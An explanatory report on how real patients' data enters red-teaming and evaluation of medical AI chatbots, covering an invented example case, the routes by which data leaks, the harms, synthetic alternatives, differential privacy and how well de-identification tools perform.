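# Handling sensitive personal data in AI red-teaming and evaluation

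## How does personal data get into AI tests?

In an evaluation of an AI system, a tester gives the system a set of inputs, records the outputs and judges them against a standard. Red-teaming is a kind of evaluation in which the tester tries to make the system fail or cause harm, to find its faults before other people run into them. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military, which had some of its own forces play the enemy in war games. The colour comes from the Cold War, when that enemy was the Soviet Union. Computer security later borrowed the method for staged break-ins, and AI developers then adopted it. An AI red team mostly writes prompts, the messages a user sends to a chatbot, and looks for the ones that produce false, biased or dangerous answers.

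The scope of the term "AI red-teaming" is unsettled. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which would cover almost any careful test. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) quote the order in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They compared six real exercises and found no agreement on scope, method or reporting. Gillespie and colleagues list company employees, outside experts, crowdworkers and volunteers as testers. More than 2,000 volunteers attacked chatbots at the DEFCON hacking conference in 2023.

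Medical red-teamers often ask realistic questions rather than hostile ones. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where 46 participants, 18 of them with a clinical background, asked chatbots the kind of thing a well-meaning clinician would ask. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) told their 80 participants to leave out commands that nobody would type in real care. This realism brings in personal data because a tester who wants to know whether a chatbot would miss a tumour needs a patient to describe, and the easiest patient to think of is one the tester has treated.

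Suppose twelve clinicians at one clinic want to know whether a chatbot gives safe advice before they let their colleagues use it. They choose 300 past patient cases, about 25 each, type them in and grade the answers. The chatbot is hosted, which means it runs on the computers of the company that offers it (the provider), so typing in a case sends its data outside the clinic. The clinicians are the testers. The people in the case are the patients and anyone else the cases describe, and they usually don't know about the test.

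### What identifies a person

One of the 300 cases might read like this invented example. Ingrid Solberg, record number 40718, is 44 and the only harbour pilot in a small port. She came in on 3 March with jerking movements in both hands. Her father died of Huntington's disease, a brain disorder that each child of an affected parent has a one-in-two chance of inheriting. She has not told her brother about the appointment.

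Ingrid Solberg's name and record number are direct identifiers, because either one alone singles her out. Her age, her job, the port and the suspected diagnosis are quasi-identifiers, which point to her only in combination. De-identification means removing or altering such details. If the clinicians replace the name and number with "Patient 17" and keep a list that links 17 to her chart, they have pseudonymised the data, and anyone who holds the list can reverse it. Data is anonymous only when no one can reasonably identify the person. Her case would not be anonymous even if the list were destroyed, because people who know the port would recognise her as its pilot.

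In practice, people mix these terms up, usually by treating names as the only problem. In June 2026, staff at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York put patient data into AI tools against the institution's rules. *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (葉, 2026), which draws on The HIPAA Journal, reports that the data held no patient names or contact details. It did hold medical record numbers, radiology examination numbers, the date and time of each examination, and clinical information that could include diagnoses and past operations. A record number is a direct identifier for anyone who can look it up, which includes many people in a hospital.

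The curators of MIMIC-IV, a large collection of American hospital records that many researchers use to build tests, removed identifying data more thoroughly. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), which builds on MIMIC-IV, lists what they took out: names, telephone numbers, device identifiers and any place smaller than a state. They also shifted all of a patient's dates by a random amount, so that no one can recover the true calendar dates. The diagnoses have to stay because the tests depend on them. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), another test set made from real health records, acknowledges a remaining risk of re-identification (working out who a de-identified record describes), especially for patients with rare conditions or distinctive findings.

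### Four routes

Personal data gets into a test in one of four ways. A tester types in a real case from their work, an institution turns its records into a test set, a provider replays its users' conversations, or the model being tested produces or accesses data about real people.

Testers can type in a case without preparation, leaving little trace of where it came from. Chang and colleagues gave participants synthetic patient notes but also let them develop their own scenarios, and those with clinical backgrounds drew on patient cases as well as hypothetical ones. At Balazadeh and colleagues' workshop, each group asked one of its clinicians to describe their daily work, then wrote prompts to fit it. One prompt asks who should get priority for a transplant, a 45-year-old woman with a named liver disease, a severity score and a body mass index, or a man with alcohol-related liver disease.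 The wording doesn't show whether either patient is real. Testers also can't rely on the chatbot to warn them about entering personal data. Chang and colleagues' synthetic notes contained identifiers, but none of the answers involving them warned against giving such information to a public chatbot. The answers came from four versions of ChatGPT dating from 2023 and 2024.

No register of such exercises exists, so it is hard to say how often testers enter real patients' data this way, but ordinary hospital work gives some idea of how readily it happens. *歐盟法規重疊難遵從 歐洲醫師私用ChatGPT引發病患隱私隱憂* (商傳媒, 2026) summarises an investigation in which the researcher Júlia Keserű and her team interviewed more than 50 hospital staff, academics and patient advocates in Europe. They found that doctors were entering patient data into ChatGPT and Gemini to get through their paperwork, without approval and without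 de-identifying it. *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI* (Diaz, 2026) reports on a single worker's upload in the United States. 葉 cites a survey in which 40 per cent of hospital employees had seen colleagues use unauthorised AI tools and 20 per cent admitted to doing so themselves. As far as the reports show, none of this was red-teaming, so it does not establish what testers do, though the twelve clinicians would be entering data in the same way, with a better reason and perhaps less unease.

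When an institution builds a test set from its records, more records are involved and the institution usually takes more care. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) started from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient. Three physicians sampled these and picked 149 candidates. Before any specialist reviewed them, physicians rewrote each case by hand, changing exact ages, laboratory values, medication lists and other details that did not affect the clinical question, so that no case matched a real record. One hundred cases passed the review. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of chatbots that explain hospital discharge to patients, used MIMIC-IV under a data use agreement, which a clinic using its own records would not have unless it wrote one. *DischargeBench* sent prompts to OpenAI only through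 a connection with zero data retention, a contract term that bars the provider from storing prompts and answers after responding, and ran the open-source models on the researchers' own machines.

A provider already has realistic test material in what its users have typed. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes feeding about 1.3 million de-identified conversations to newer models to see how they would respond. Outsiders can do something similar with public collections of chat logs. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who make or use red-teaming datasets, four of whom had built test material from exchanges between people and chatbots. A test case built this way may describe the user or someone the user was writing about, such as a husband, pupil or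 employee. If one of the twelve clinicians allows the provider to use chats to improve its models, the clinic's 300 cases could become someone else's test material.

The fourth route is the model's output, which can contain personal data even when the prompt contains no real data. In the exercise by Chang and colleagues, a participant described a patient with breathing trouble and asked for examples of people with similar symptoms. GPT-3.5 returned a list of celebrities, each with an illness attached. A clinical reviewer found that most of the entries were made up but a couple were true. The transcript now contains health claims about living people who had nothing to do with the test, and a false diagnosis can stay attached to a person's name just as a true one can. A model with web search or access to a file store can also fetch real information that the tester never asked for. This route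 is the least documented of the four, and the celebrity list is a single example from an old model.

### The path of one case

Ingrid Solberg's case begins in her chart. The clinic decides who may open the chart and can see who did. To prepare the test, a clinician copies the relevant paragraph into a working document, perhaps on a laptop, creating the first copy outside the chart. Pasting it into the chat window creates another in the history of whatever account the clinician is using.

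The provider keeps its copy in a prompt log, a record of what users sent to the model and what it answered. Answers tend to repeat details from the question, so the log may well hold her symptoms and her father's disease twice. How long they stay there depends on the contract and the provider's policy. Privacy-Web, relaying a warning from the Dutch data protection authority, notes that most chatbot companies store everything users enter, and that the person whose data it is will not know what the company does with it. Another company can also handle the prompt before it reaches the provider. Wu and colleagues reached some models directly and others through OpenRouter, a service that forwards prompts to many providers.

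Whoever then judges the answer needs to see the case. Chang and colleagues used a pool of six medical students, with two evaluating each prompt and response and a third breaking ties. The provider's employees or contractors may also read the exchange if the provider's terms allow it. Automatic grading reduces the number of human readers but sends the text out again. Wu and colleagues had one Google model match each answer to a list of good and bad actions, and a second model check the result. They also asked the makers of several clinical AI products for zero data retention, but their stated reason was to protect the benchmark's integrity by keeping the questions from leaking. The risk to patients was lower because the cases had already been rewritten.

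The grades go into a scoring sheet, often next to the prompt so that colleagues can check them. If the clinic publishes its results, the most striking failures end up in an appendix. Balazadeh and colleagues printed the prompts that had produced harmful answers, along with the answers, and Chang and colleagues put their whole dataset online. In three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, the organisers made examples public, and in one of these they released all 38,961 attacks. After publication, the clinic permanently loses track of the case, because other testers download such collections. Ten of the 22 people interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had reused existing datasets.

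A single question about a single patient can leave copies in a working document, a chat account, a provider's log, a grader's files, a scoring sheet and a public appendix. Repeating the question adds more copies. Chang and colleagues put 376 prompts to four versions of ChatGPT and got 1,504 responses, the last batch in September 2024, long after the event. Testing the clinic's 300 cases the same way would produce 1,200 exchanges. The order in which these copies are made matters more than their number, because authors tend to remove identifying details when they prepare a case for publication, the copy strangers will read. By then the unedited text is already in the earlier copies. If the clinicians want to take out the name, the port and the pilot's licence, they have to do it before the first prompt.

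### Who can be harmed

Ingrid Solberg stands to lose the most. Most plainly, her employer, an insurer or a neighbour could learn that she may have a disease that would end her career as a pilot. Stigma can follow even if the diagnosis is wrong, and is worse for some conditions than others. Data on 16 patients at two mental health facilities in Washington State went into ChatGPT, according to 葉. One employee used a personal account to draft case summaries that included names, diagnoses and medication. Many patients would want to keep private even the fact that they receive mental health care. The usual remedies do little about these harms. Johns Hopkins, Diaz reports, offered credit monitoring, which helps against identity theft but does nothing about an exposed diagnosis.

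The case also includes her brother. Their father's illness gives him the same one-in-two chance, so the text discloses medical information about a man who may never have visited the clinic. It also records that his sister is keeping something from him. De-identification aimed only at the patient can easily leave information about him in the text.

Uploading patient data may also weaken trust. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024) reports that a family doctor's assistant entered patients' details into a chatbot-based program, and the details were then stored on the technology company's servers. The regulator's spokeswoman said people must be able to trust that their medical information is safe. A patient who gets a letter about such an upload may say less at the next appointment, leaving the clinician with a less complete history. This seems likely but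 is unproven. Weill Cornell, for its part, said it had found no sign that anyone had misused the data.

Testers also face risks. The log shows their accounts and what they wrote, and the Weill Cornell upload included healthcare providers' names along with patients' record numbers. A clinician who was checking whether a tool was safe may have to explain a privacy breach to an employer. After the upload was discovered, Weill Cornell suspended the related research, asked for the data to be deleted and sent the staff involved for further training.

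## Why use real cases, and can invented ones replace them?

Using a real patient's case in a test exposes that patient to harm, so a tester needs to know what the real case adds, which is mostly mess. A clinician who invents a patient with Huntington's disease will remember to include the jerking movements and the affected father, because they are the point of the case. She is less likely to include an unrelated complaint, an out-of-date medication list or an ambiguous abbreviation. Real charts are full of these and often lack information the doctor needs.

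Wu and colleagues built their benchmark from specialist consultations because a primary care doctor who writes to a specialist may not know which facts matter, so the question arrives with distractions and gaps. For each of their 100 cases, specialists approved ten changes, such as an extra item of medical history, that should not have altered the advice. All the models did worse on the changed versions, which suggests that small details affect their answers.

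Large sets of real records have exposed weaknesses too. Balazadeh and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which models did poorly. Hager and colleagues tested open-source models on 2,400 hospital cases, and Williams and colleagues tested two versions of GPT on 10,000 emergency department visits. Those models are old, but Wu and colleagues tested much newer ones in 2026 and still found potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 per cent of cases.

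Messy details can also be invented. Wu and colleagues had a language model propose twenty changes per case, and the specialists picked ten, so the details that led the models to make mistakes didn't come from real patients. Testers may need real cases to learn which kinds of details cause mistakes, but once they know, they can invent more.

Most published tests of language models in healthcare don't use real patient data. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* reports that Bedi and colleagues examined 519 such studies and found that only 5 per cent used data from real patient care. The share is higher in eye medicine, where *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* found that 45 of 187 studies used real patient data and another 48 gave too little detail to tell. If any of those 48 did use patients' data, readers can't know how the researchers protected it.

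### Two exercises with clinicians

The Stanford-led exercise by Chang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on realistic clinical scenarios, some of them based on patients. The published abstract has "real-world clinical cases", which suggests real patients, whereas the 2024 preprint by Chang, Farah and colleagues, *Red Teaming Large Language Models in Medicine*, has "real world clinical use cases", meaning situations in which a doctor might use a chatbot. The methods are much the same, but only the published version adds that clinicians drew on patient cases as well as hypothetical ones. Neither version describes anyone pasting in patient records, and it is unclear how closely the scenarios followed real people. One published prompt gives the full name and age of a man the user claims to have just seen, and nothing in the prompt marks him as invented.

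Each team had at least one physician and one computer scientist or engineer. The teams wrote difficult prompts, and the reviewers judged the answers for safety, privacy, accuracy and bias. Of the 1,504 answers, 303 (20.1 per cent) were inappropriate. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate at 25.8 per cent, followed by GPT-4o at 20.4, GPT-4 with web access at 17.8 and plain GPT-4 at 16.5. On 81 of the 376 prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an acceptable answer and at least one later version did not.

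OpenAI has since retired these models, so the rates are out of date. They also didn't measure how often the models erred in everyday use, because participants wrote their prompts to expose faults. The exercise is still useful evidence about invented material, because the organisers' synthetic notes had the abbreviations and clutter of real ones and did expose errors. One note listed a caesarean section among past operations, but the model stated that the patient had never been pregnant. Another mentioned at the bottom, in an abbreviation, that the patient was wearing compression devices to prevent blood clots, but the model answered that the patient was getting nothing to prevent them.

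At the 2024 workshop run by Balazadeh and colleagues, twelve groups spent about two hours testing four models and reported 32 prompts that had produced harmful or wrong answers. The most common faults were made-up facts and misread images. One group told GPT-4o to act as a joint-replacement surgeon and described a 79-year-old woman with knee pain and a shooting pain down the back of her leg. GPT-4o suggested a knee replacement, but the clinicians suspected sciatica or another cause that a knee replacement would not fix. Another prompt asked about "Metamorphosia", a misspelling of metamorphopsia, which is a distortion of vision, and Llama 3 explained how caterpillars turn into butterflies. That prompt did not involve a patient, but a tidy test set would probably have used the correct spelling.

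The organisers repeated the prompts two to four months later, and 27 of 37 failures recurred on the model that had first produced them. They had collected only failures, so the workshop gives no error rate.

In both exercises, much of the realism came from what clinicians know and how they write. Images are harder to produce without patients, since an X-ray usually comes from a real person. One workshop participant exposed an error in GPT-4o by uploading the same X-ray of a badly curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery. The model described a significant improvement.

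### How recent tests on real records handle privacy

Stanford's ethics committee approved how Wu and colleagues handled the data. When the team rewrote the cases to protect patients, they also added missing information so that every case was clear enough to judge. This removed some of the gaps that had made the real consultations attractive, and the team acknowledge that it may have improved the scores. They report no run on the original text, so it's hard to say how much difference this made. They published only 30 per cent of the cases, to stop models from learning the answers, and this also limits how much of the patient material circulates.

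A hospital can instead test a model on its own machines, so that no record has to leave. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), researchers chose open-source models that a hospital can run this way. They wrote 1,664 questions and answers about the records of 183 people who were having breast cancer screening or treatment, and gave the models each patient's full history, which would take enormous effort to rewrite by hand. However, the twelve clinicians want to know whether a hosted chatbot is safe, and testing a different model locally won't tell them.

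*DischargeBench* sent real, de-identified records to a hosted model. This tests the relevant model on real cases, but patients' privacy then depends on the zero-retention contract and on how well the identifiers were removed.

A test can also mix real and synthetic records. *EHRStruct* (2025) draws half of its 2,200 test items from a synthetic dataset and half from real intensive-care records. GPT-4o wrote the questions from sampled rows of the data, so rows from the real half went into a commercial model while the test was still being built. A privacy plan that covers only the test itself could easily leave out this step.

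### Cases that clinicians write or combine

The simplest substitute for a real case is one that a clinician makes up. It costs little, can target a particular danger, and can be sent to any provider. But the writer knows the answer and tends to include clues that point clearly to it. A second clinician can help by adding irrelevant history and removing a fact or two.

Invented cases can also include details of real patients. A clinician asked to invent a Huntington's case may well describe a harbour pilot because she once treated one, and she may not notice that she's doing it. A colleague who knows the clinic's patients could read the cases before the test and flag any that seem familiar.

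A composite combines details from several patients, perhaps the symptoms from one, the job from another and the family from a third. No single chart matches the whole, but one detail can still identify someone. If the job is the only harbour pilot in a small port, it can identify the pilot even when the symptoms come from someone else. The details must also fit together medically. Laboratory values from one patient and a medication list from another may describe someone who couldn't exist, in which case a strange answer from the chatbot is weak evidence of a fault. Making a composite also requires opening more charts than using one real case does. Wu and colleagues used a similar method, adding and removing details freely, but they based each case on a single consultation. How well true composites protect people seems largely unmeasured.

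### Notes that a model generates

A clinician could ask a chatbot to invent the 300 cases from short descriptions. This would use no patient's data, but the cases are likely to be stereotyped. When participants in the Stanford-led exercise asked the models to fill in the blanks in a medical note, the models made a Chinese patient a computer programmer. They gave a White patient a supportive family and a love of gardening, but described a Black patient as divorced, living alone and on bad terms with his relatives. Newer models may do this less, but a model that fills in the most likely details will rarely give a patient an unusual job, such as harbour pilot.

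Another option is to have a model rewrite real notes. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) compared prediction models trained on rewritten notes with models trained on the originals. There was little difference on three broad prediction tasks. On assigning diagnosis codes, where the model must choose among about 8,000, scores fell by 4 to 10 per cent because the rewriting had lost fine detail. Rewriting the notes in smaller chunks recovered much of that detail. The loss matters for testing because fine detail is the main reason to start from a real note. The clinic would also have to do the rewriting on its own machines, since a hosted chatbot would receive the original notes.

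The most ambitious method is to train a model on thousands of real notes and use it to generate new ones. The new notes can repeat parts of the real ones. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text, and it usually learns general patterns, such as what tends to follow "family history". Sometimes it also retains a particular string, such as a name, and produces it again in a similar context, which researchers call memorisation. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) cites evidence that the risk depends on the kind of content, how often it occurs and when it appears in training.

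*Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) tested whether a model would reproduce personal details by planting five strings of them in its training notes, each repeated 100 times. Without special protection, three of the five appeared in the generated notes. A hundred repetitions is a harsh test, though one patient's name can appear in dozens of notes during a long hospital stay.

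A model can also reveal that someone's record was in its training data without repeating any of the record. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reports a small but measurable leak of this kind from a model that answers questions about health records. If all the training notes came from a psychiatric ward, learning that a person's note was among them is enough to do harm. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work by Meeus and colleagues showing that this information may remain detectable in generated or rewritten text.

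The usual formal protection is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the result. Suppose D and D′ are two sets of notes that differ by a single note, and A is the training process. A is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

The privacy setting is ε (epsilon), and smaller values are stricter. At ε = 1, adding or removing Ingrid Solberg's note can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 4 the factor is about 55, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, which is a weak formal guarantee. Engineers enforce the limit by capping the effect of each training example and adding random noise. They also accept a small extra probability, called delta, that the limit fails.

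Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, trained three models this way on 1,304 clinical notes. The names and other identifiers in the notes were realistic stand-ins, so the experiment put no patient at risk. They gave each model up to 200 key phrases from a real note, with identifiers filtered out, and asked for a new note. They then counted how many original notes had an identifier reappear in the new version. The table gives their averages over three runs with the shorter prompts.

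| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No differential privacy | ε = 1, identifiers left in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 30 | 29 | 293 |
| Llama 2 7B | 13 | 19 | 25 | 273 |
| GPT-2 Large | 15 | 28 | 49 | 39 |

Differential privacy helped GPT-2 a good deal but Llama 3.1 hardly at all. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to the scope of the guarantee, which limits what an outsider can infer about whether a whole note was in the training set but does not stop a single word from that note from appearing. One training note described a man who worked at Alaska Air. The prompt kept the phrase "continues to work at Alaska", and the model wrote that he worked at Alaska Airlines, revealing his employer without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also covers one note at a time, so it is weaker for a patient with five notes in the set. At ε = 1, the factor for all five together can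 reach e^5, or about 148.

Some of these reappearances may be lucky guesses, since a model that had never seen the notes could also complete "Alaska" with "Airlines". The team reports no comparison with such a model. Guessing is less likely to explain the last column of the table, where the number of affected notes rose about tenfold for Llama 3.1 and twentyfold for Llama 2 when the team stopped filtering the prompts. Most of the exposure came from what people typed in, which differential privacy in training does not protect.

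The generated notes were also poor substitutes for the originals. Notes generated by Llama 3.1 contained only about a fifth of the requested key phrases word for word, with or without differential privacy. Exact matching misses paraphrases, but a tester who needs an unusual combination of details can't rely on the generated notes to preserve it.

### Which tests need real cases

Invented cases are enough when testers want to know whether a model can fail in a particular way. The clinicians can check for a dangerous drug combination, a missed warning sign or a willingness to agree with a bad plan without using a real patient's chart. For some tests, invented cases are better. To look for racial bias, Chang and colleagues sent prompts that differed only in the patient's race, gender or name, and real records don't come in such pairs. A test of whether a chatbot objects to receiving personal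 data needs identifiers, but they can be fake.

Real records are hard to replace when a model must work with the record itself, as in assigning diagnosis codes or finding one fact in ten years of notes. A clinic can often run such a test on its own machines, if the model it wants to use can run there. Real cases also help testers find failures that nobody thought to look for, and a modest number of carefully rewritten cases may be enough for this. Developers can also look for these unexpected failures by replaying their users' conversations.

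The best reason to use real cases is to learn how often a tool would fail on a clinic's own patients. That requires a representative sample. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the error rates from their selected cases as rates in real care. The twelve clinicians would have the same problem if each picked 25 cases, because people tend to pick the patients they remember. They would expose 300 people's data and still not know the error rate. A random sample of the clinic's records would give them a usable estimate, and invented cases could test for the dangers they already have in mind.

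## How well does removing identifiers work?

A clinic that decides to use real cases will usually try to remove identifying details before it sends any prompts. Software does this well for details with a fixed format, such as dates and record numbers. It is less reliable for names, and least reliable for places and local shorthand. Results also vary so much between hospitals that a published score is a poor predictor of how well a tool will work on the clinic's own notes.

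### What counts as de-identified in the United States

The privacy rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, gives American clinics a legal definition of de-identified data. *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, in eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), allows two methods of de-identification, Safe Harbor and Expert Determination.

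Safe Harbor is a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier. The clinic must remove names, places smaller than a state (apart from the first three digits of most ZIP codes), dates more exact than a year, and ages over 89. It must also remove telephone and fax numbers, email addresses, social security numbers, and the numbers of medical records, health plans, accounts, licences, vehicles and devices. The rest of the list is web addresses, IP addresses, fingerprints and other biometric data, full-face photographs, and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The list applies to the patient's relatives, employers and household members as well as the patient. Even with all of these removed, the record doesn't qualify as de-identified if the clinic has actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone.

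Under Safe Harbor, the clinicians would have to remove Ingrid Solberg's name, her record number, the port, and the day and month of her visit. They could keep her age, the suspected diagnosis and her father's disease. The list of identifiers doesn't mention occupations, but HHS, the US health department, gives the president of a state university as an example of a job that identifies its holder. A clinic that knows a patient's job identifies them can't leave it in. Being the only harbour pilot in a small port seems similarly identifying, so the clinicians might write "works at sea" instead. They couldn't replace her name with her initials, but they could use "Patient 17", provided the clinic doesn't derive the number from her details or disclose the list that links it to her.

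Expert Determination relies on judgement instead of a checklist. An expert in the relevant statistical methods must find that the expected recipient has only a very small chance of identifying a patient, even with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the reasoning. HHS sets no number for "very small" and doesn't require the expert to have a particular academic degree. The expert can delete a value, make it vaguer ("in her forties") or change it slightly (45 instead of 44).

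Once a record meets either standard, HIPAA's privacy rule no longer restricts its use. HHS describes the remaining risk that someone could identify a patient as very small but not zero, even when the clinic has scrubbed the text correctly.

### How the tools find identifiers

The oldest tools use patterns and dictionaries. A pattern describes the shape of an identifier, such as a run of digits after the words "record number". A dictionary is a list of known names or places, and the tool flags any word on it. The mistakes these tools make are easy to understand. They miss a surname that isn't on the list, and they may delete "rose" from "her temperature rose" because Rose is a first name.

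A trained tagger learns from notes in which people have marked the identifiers. It labels each word as a name, a date, a place or ordinary text, partly from the words around it, so it can recognise "Solberg" as a name after "Mrs" even if the surname never appeared in its training notes. It also learns the writing conventions of those notes, which may differ from those at another hospital.

A language model can find identifiers from instructions alone. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) describes an open-source tool that passes each note in short sections to a model on a single workstation and asks for a list of identifiers. Ordinary software then replaces each listed item in the note, ignoring any that the model made up. On the nursing notes that Burkin used for development, pattern matching alone found 26 per cent of the identifiers, a trained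 tagger 87 per cent and the language model 96 per cent. The tagger and the language model together found 99 per cent, mainly because the tagger caught place names that the model had missed. Asking the model to check its own list made it discard about a quarter of the true identifiers.

After removing an identifier, the tool can leave a blank, add a label, or insert a realistic substitute. Substitutes give the chatbot more natural text to read, and they make any real name the tool missed harder to spot among the invented ones.

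### Why a score from one hospital may not hold in another

Two measures of a tool's performance are recall, the share of identifiers it finds, and precision, the share of the items it flags that really are identifiers. A tool with low recall exposes patients, and one with low precision removes ordinary text. Some developers instead report accuracy, the share of all words the tool handles correctly, but this can mislead because most words in a note are not identifiers. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tool called Deidentify was 98 per cent accurate on discharge summaries but missed 17 per cent of the identifying words.

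*Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes* (Moore, Ranisau and colleagues, 2023) compared six tools on six sets of notes. The tools consistently did worse than their developers had reported. In one set, nursing notes from intensive care, a trained tagger found only 39 per cent of the names, while two dictionary tools found 97 per cent.

Those two dictionary tools seem to have done well more because of familiarity with the notes than because of their method. The notes came from a Boston hospital. The developers of one tool had built it on that same collection, and the developers of the other had used notes from the same hospital. Philter, a dictionary tool from elsewhere, found about two thirds of the names. On discharge summaries from a 2006 competition, the two Boston tools found 47 and 39 per cent of names, and the tagger found 63 per cent. On radiology reports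 from a Toronto children's hospital, no tool found more than 57 per cent, and the tagger found 14 per cent.

Tools for removing identifiers have particular trouble recognising places and institutions in records from a new source. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to run inside a hospital. It found 79 per cent of hospital names in notes from Stanford, where they had trained it, but 39 per cent in an older public collection. None of the four large language models they also tested found more than 66 per cent of locations. Dates look much the same everywhere, but telling whether a capitalised word is a town, a ward or a piece of equipment takes local knowledge. A stranger may learn more about a patient like Ingrid Solberg from the name of the port than from her surname.

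In the final comparison, Burkin used one method to score several tools on a held-out half of the Boston nursing notes and on a set of discharge summaries. The summaries had already been de-identified, and invented identifiers had been put in place of the ones removed.

| Tool | Type | Nursing notes: recall (%) | Nursing notes: precision (%) | Discharge summaries: recall (%) | Discharge summaries: precision (%) |
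|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burkin's highest-recall version | Language model, tagger and patterns | 99 | 54 | 95 | 96 |
| deid | Patterns and dictionaries | 97 | 73 | 92 | 96 |
| Stanford/Penn | Trained tagger | 96 | 64 | 74 | 98 |
| Philter | Patterns and dictionaries | 91 | 7 | 99 | 72 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Trained tagger | 33 | 59 | 29 | 96 |

Philter had low precision on the nursing notes, where about 14 of every 15 items it flagged were not identifiers. Most of the identifiers that the Stanford/Penn tagger missed in the discharge summaries were one kind of invented name, and it found more than 99 per cent of the other identifiers there. Burkin developed the tool in the top row and adjusted it on notes from the same collection. The other tools ran without adjustment, except that deid had lists made for the nursing notes. The scoring is also generous, since catching any part of an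 identifier counts as finding it.

### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

Privacy Filter, a tagger that OpenAI released for public download in April 2026, has the lowest recall in the table. It is small enough to run on a laptop. In the model card, OpenAI (2026) reports 98 per cent recall and 94 per cent precision on a large collection of synthetic text. On synthetic medical consultations and legal questions, recall fell to 80 per cent and precision to 41 per cent. Part of the drop occurred because the answer key marked only details about the person asking the question, so finding anyone else's name counted as an error. Further training on a tenth of the medical and legal training examples raised both figures to about 96 per cent.

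Even the 80 per cent is far above what Burkin measured, most likely because the tests count different things. Privacy Filter looks for eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It is meant to flag them when they relate to a private person, so it may miss a doctor's surname or the date of a blood test, both of which Burkin counted.

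Clinical notes may also contain too little context for the filter to recognise identifiers. In OpenAI's tests, the filter found 92 per cent of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" preceded them, but 32 per cent when the number appeared alone. For addresses, the figures were 41 and 21 per cent.

None of the eight categories covers occupations, so even a perfect Privacy Filter would probably leave "harbour pilot" in the text. OpenAI warns that the filter does not guarantee anonymity, and advises users to test it on their own material and have a person review medical and legal text.

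### Identifiers that the answer key misses

All of these scores depend on an answer key, a copy of the notes in which people have marked every identifier they could find. If they miss one, a tool that also misses it loses no points, and a tool that finds it is penalized for an error.

In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) found many identifiers that trained annotators had missed (PHI is protected health information, the legal term for identifiable patient data). They tested eight language models on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston, in which the annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The models flagged another 414 items. An expert reviewed 49 of these and confirmed that all were real identifiers, including the hospital's abbreviation, "TCH", the name of one of its buildings and codes for its operating rooms.

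The team then corrected the key for the ten notes with the largest discrepancies, adding 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. With a prompt that listed only the standard HIPAA categories, the best model's recall on those ten notes dropped from 97.2 to 84.7 per cent. With a prompt that also named the hospital's own kinds of identifier, recall was 98 per cent. The drop overstates the problem across the whole collection because the team picked the ten worst notes. The improvement is also somewhat overstated because the team wrote the new prompt after studying the errors in the same notes.

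Researchers disagree about whether a hospital's name must be removed. Palacios and colleagues argue that it falls under Safe Harbor's final item, other unique characteristics, because a named specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date can together identify a child. Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues, who built a de-identification tool for Greek hospital notes, say in *Morpheus* (2026) that Safe Harbor doesn't require removing it. For the twelve clinicians, the clinic's name matters less in the prompt than in any later public appendix, since the provider can probably tell from the account who is asking.

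### When removal spoils the test

A tool that removes too much can change the medical facts. Aghakasiri and colleagues ran several tools on 204 referral letters to joint specialists and 2,000 discharge summaries. For each tool selected for review, a physician and a computer scientist judged whether 500 wrong removals had changed anything clinically relevant. For the language model Llama 3.3, 89 of the 500 removals changed something clinically relevant in the letters, and 252 did in the discharge summaries. Physicians rated about three quarters of these changes as serious.

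Older tools also remove clinically relevant details. In the discharge summaries, 444 of Deidentify's wrong removals had clinical consequences. In the letters, Deidentify made nearly eight times as many wrong removals as Llama, though fewer of those sampled had clinical consequences (22, against Llama's 89). If the samples are typical, Deidentify damaged about four clinically relevant details per letter and Llama about two.

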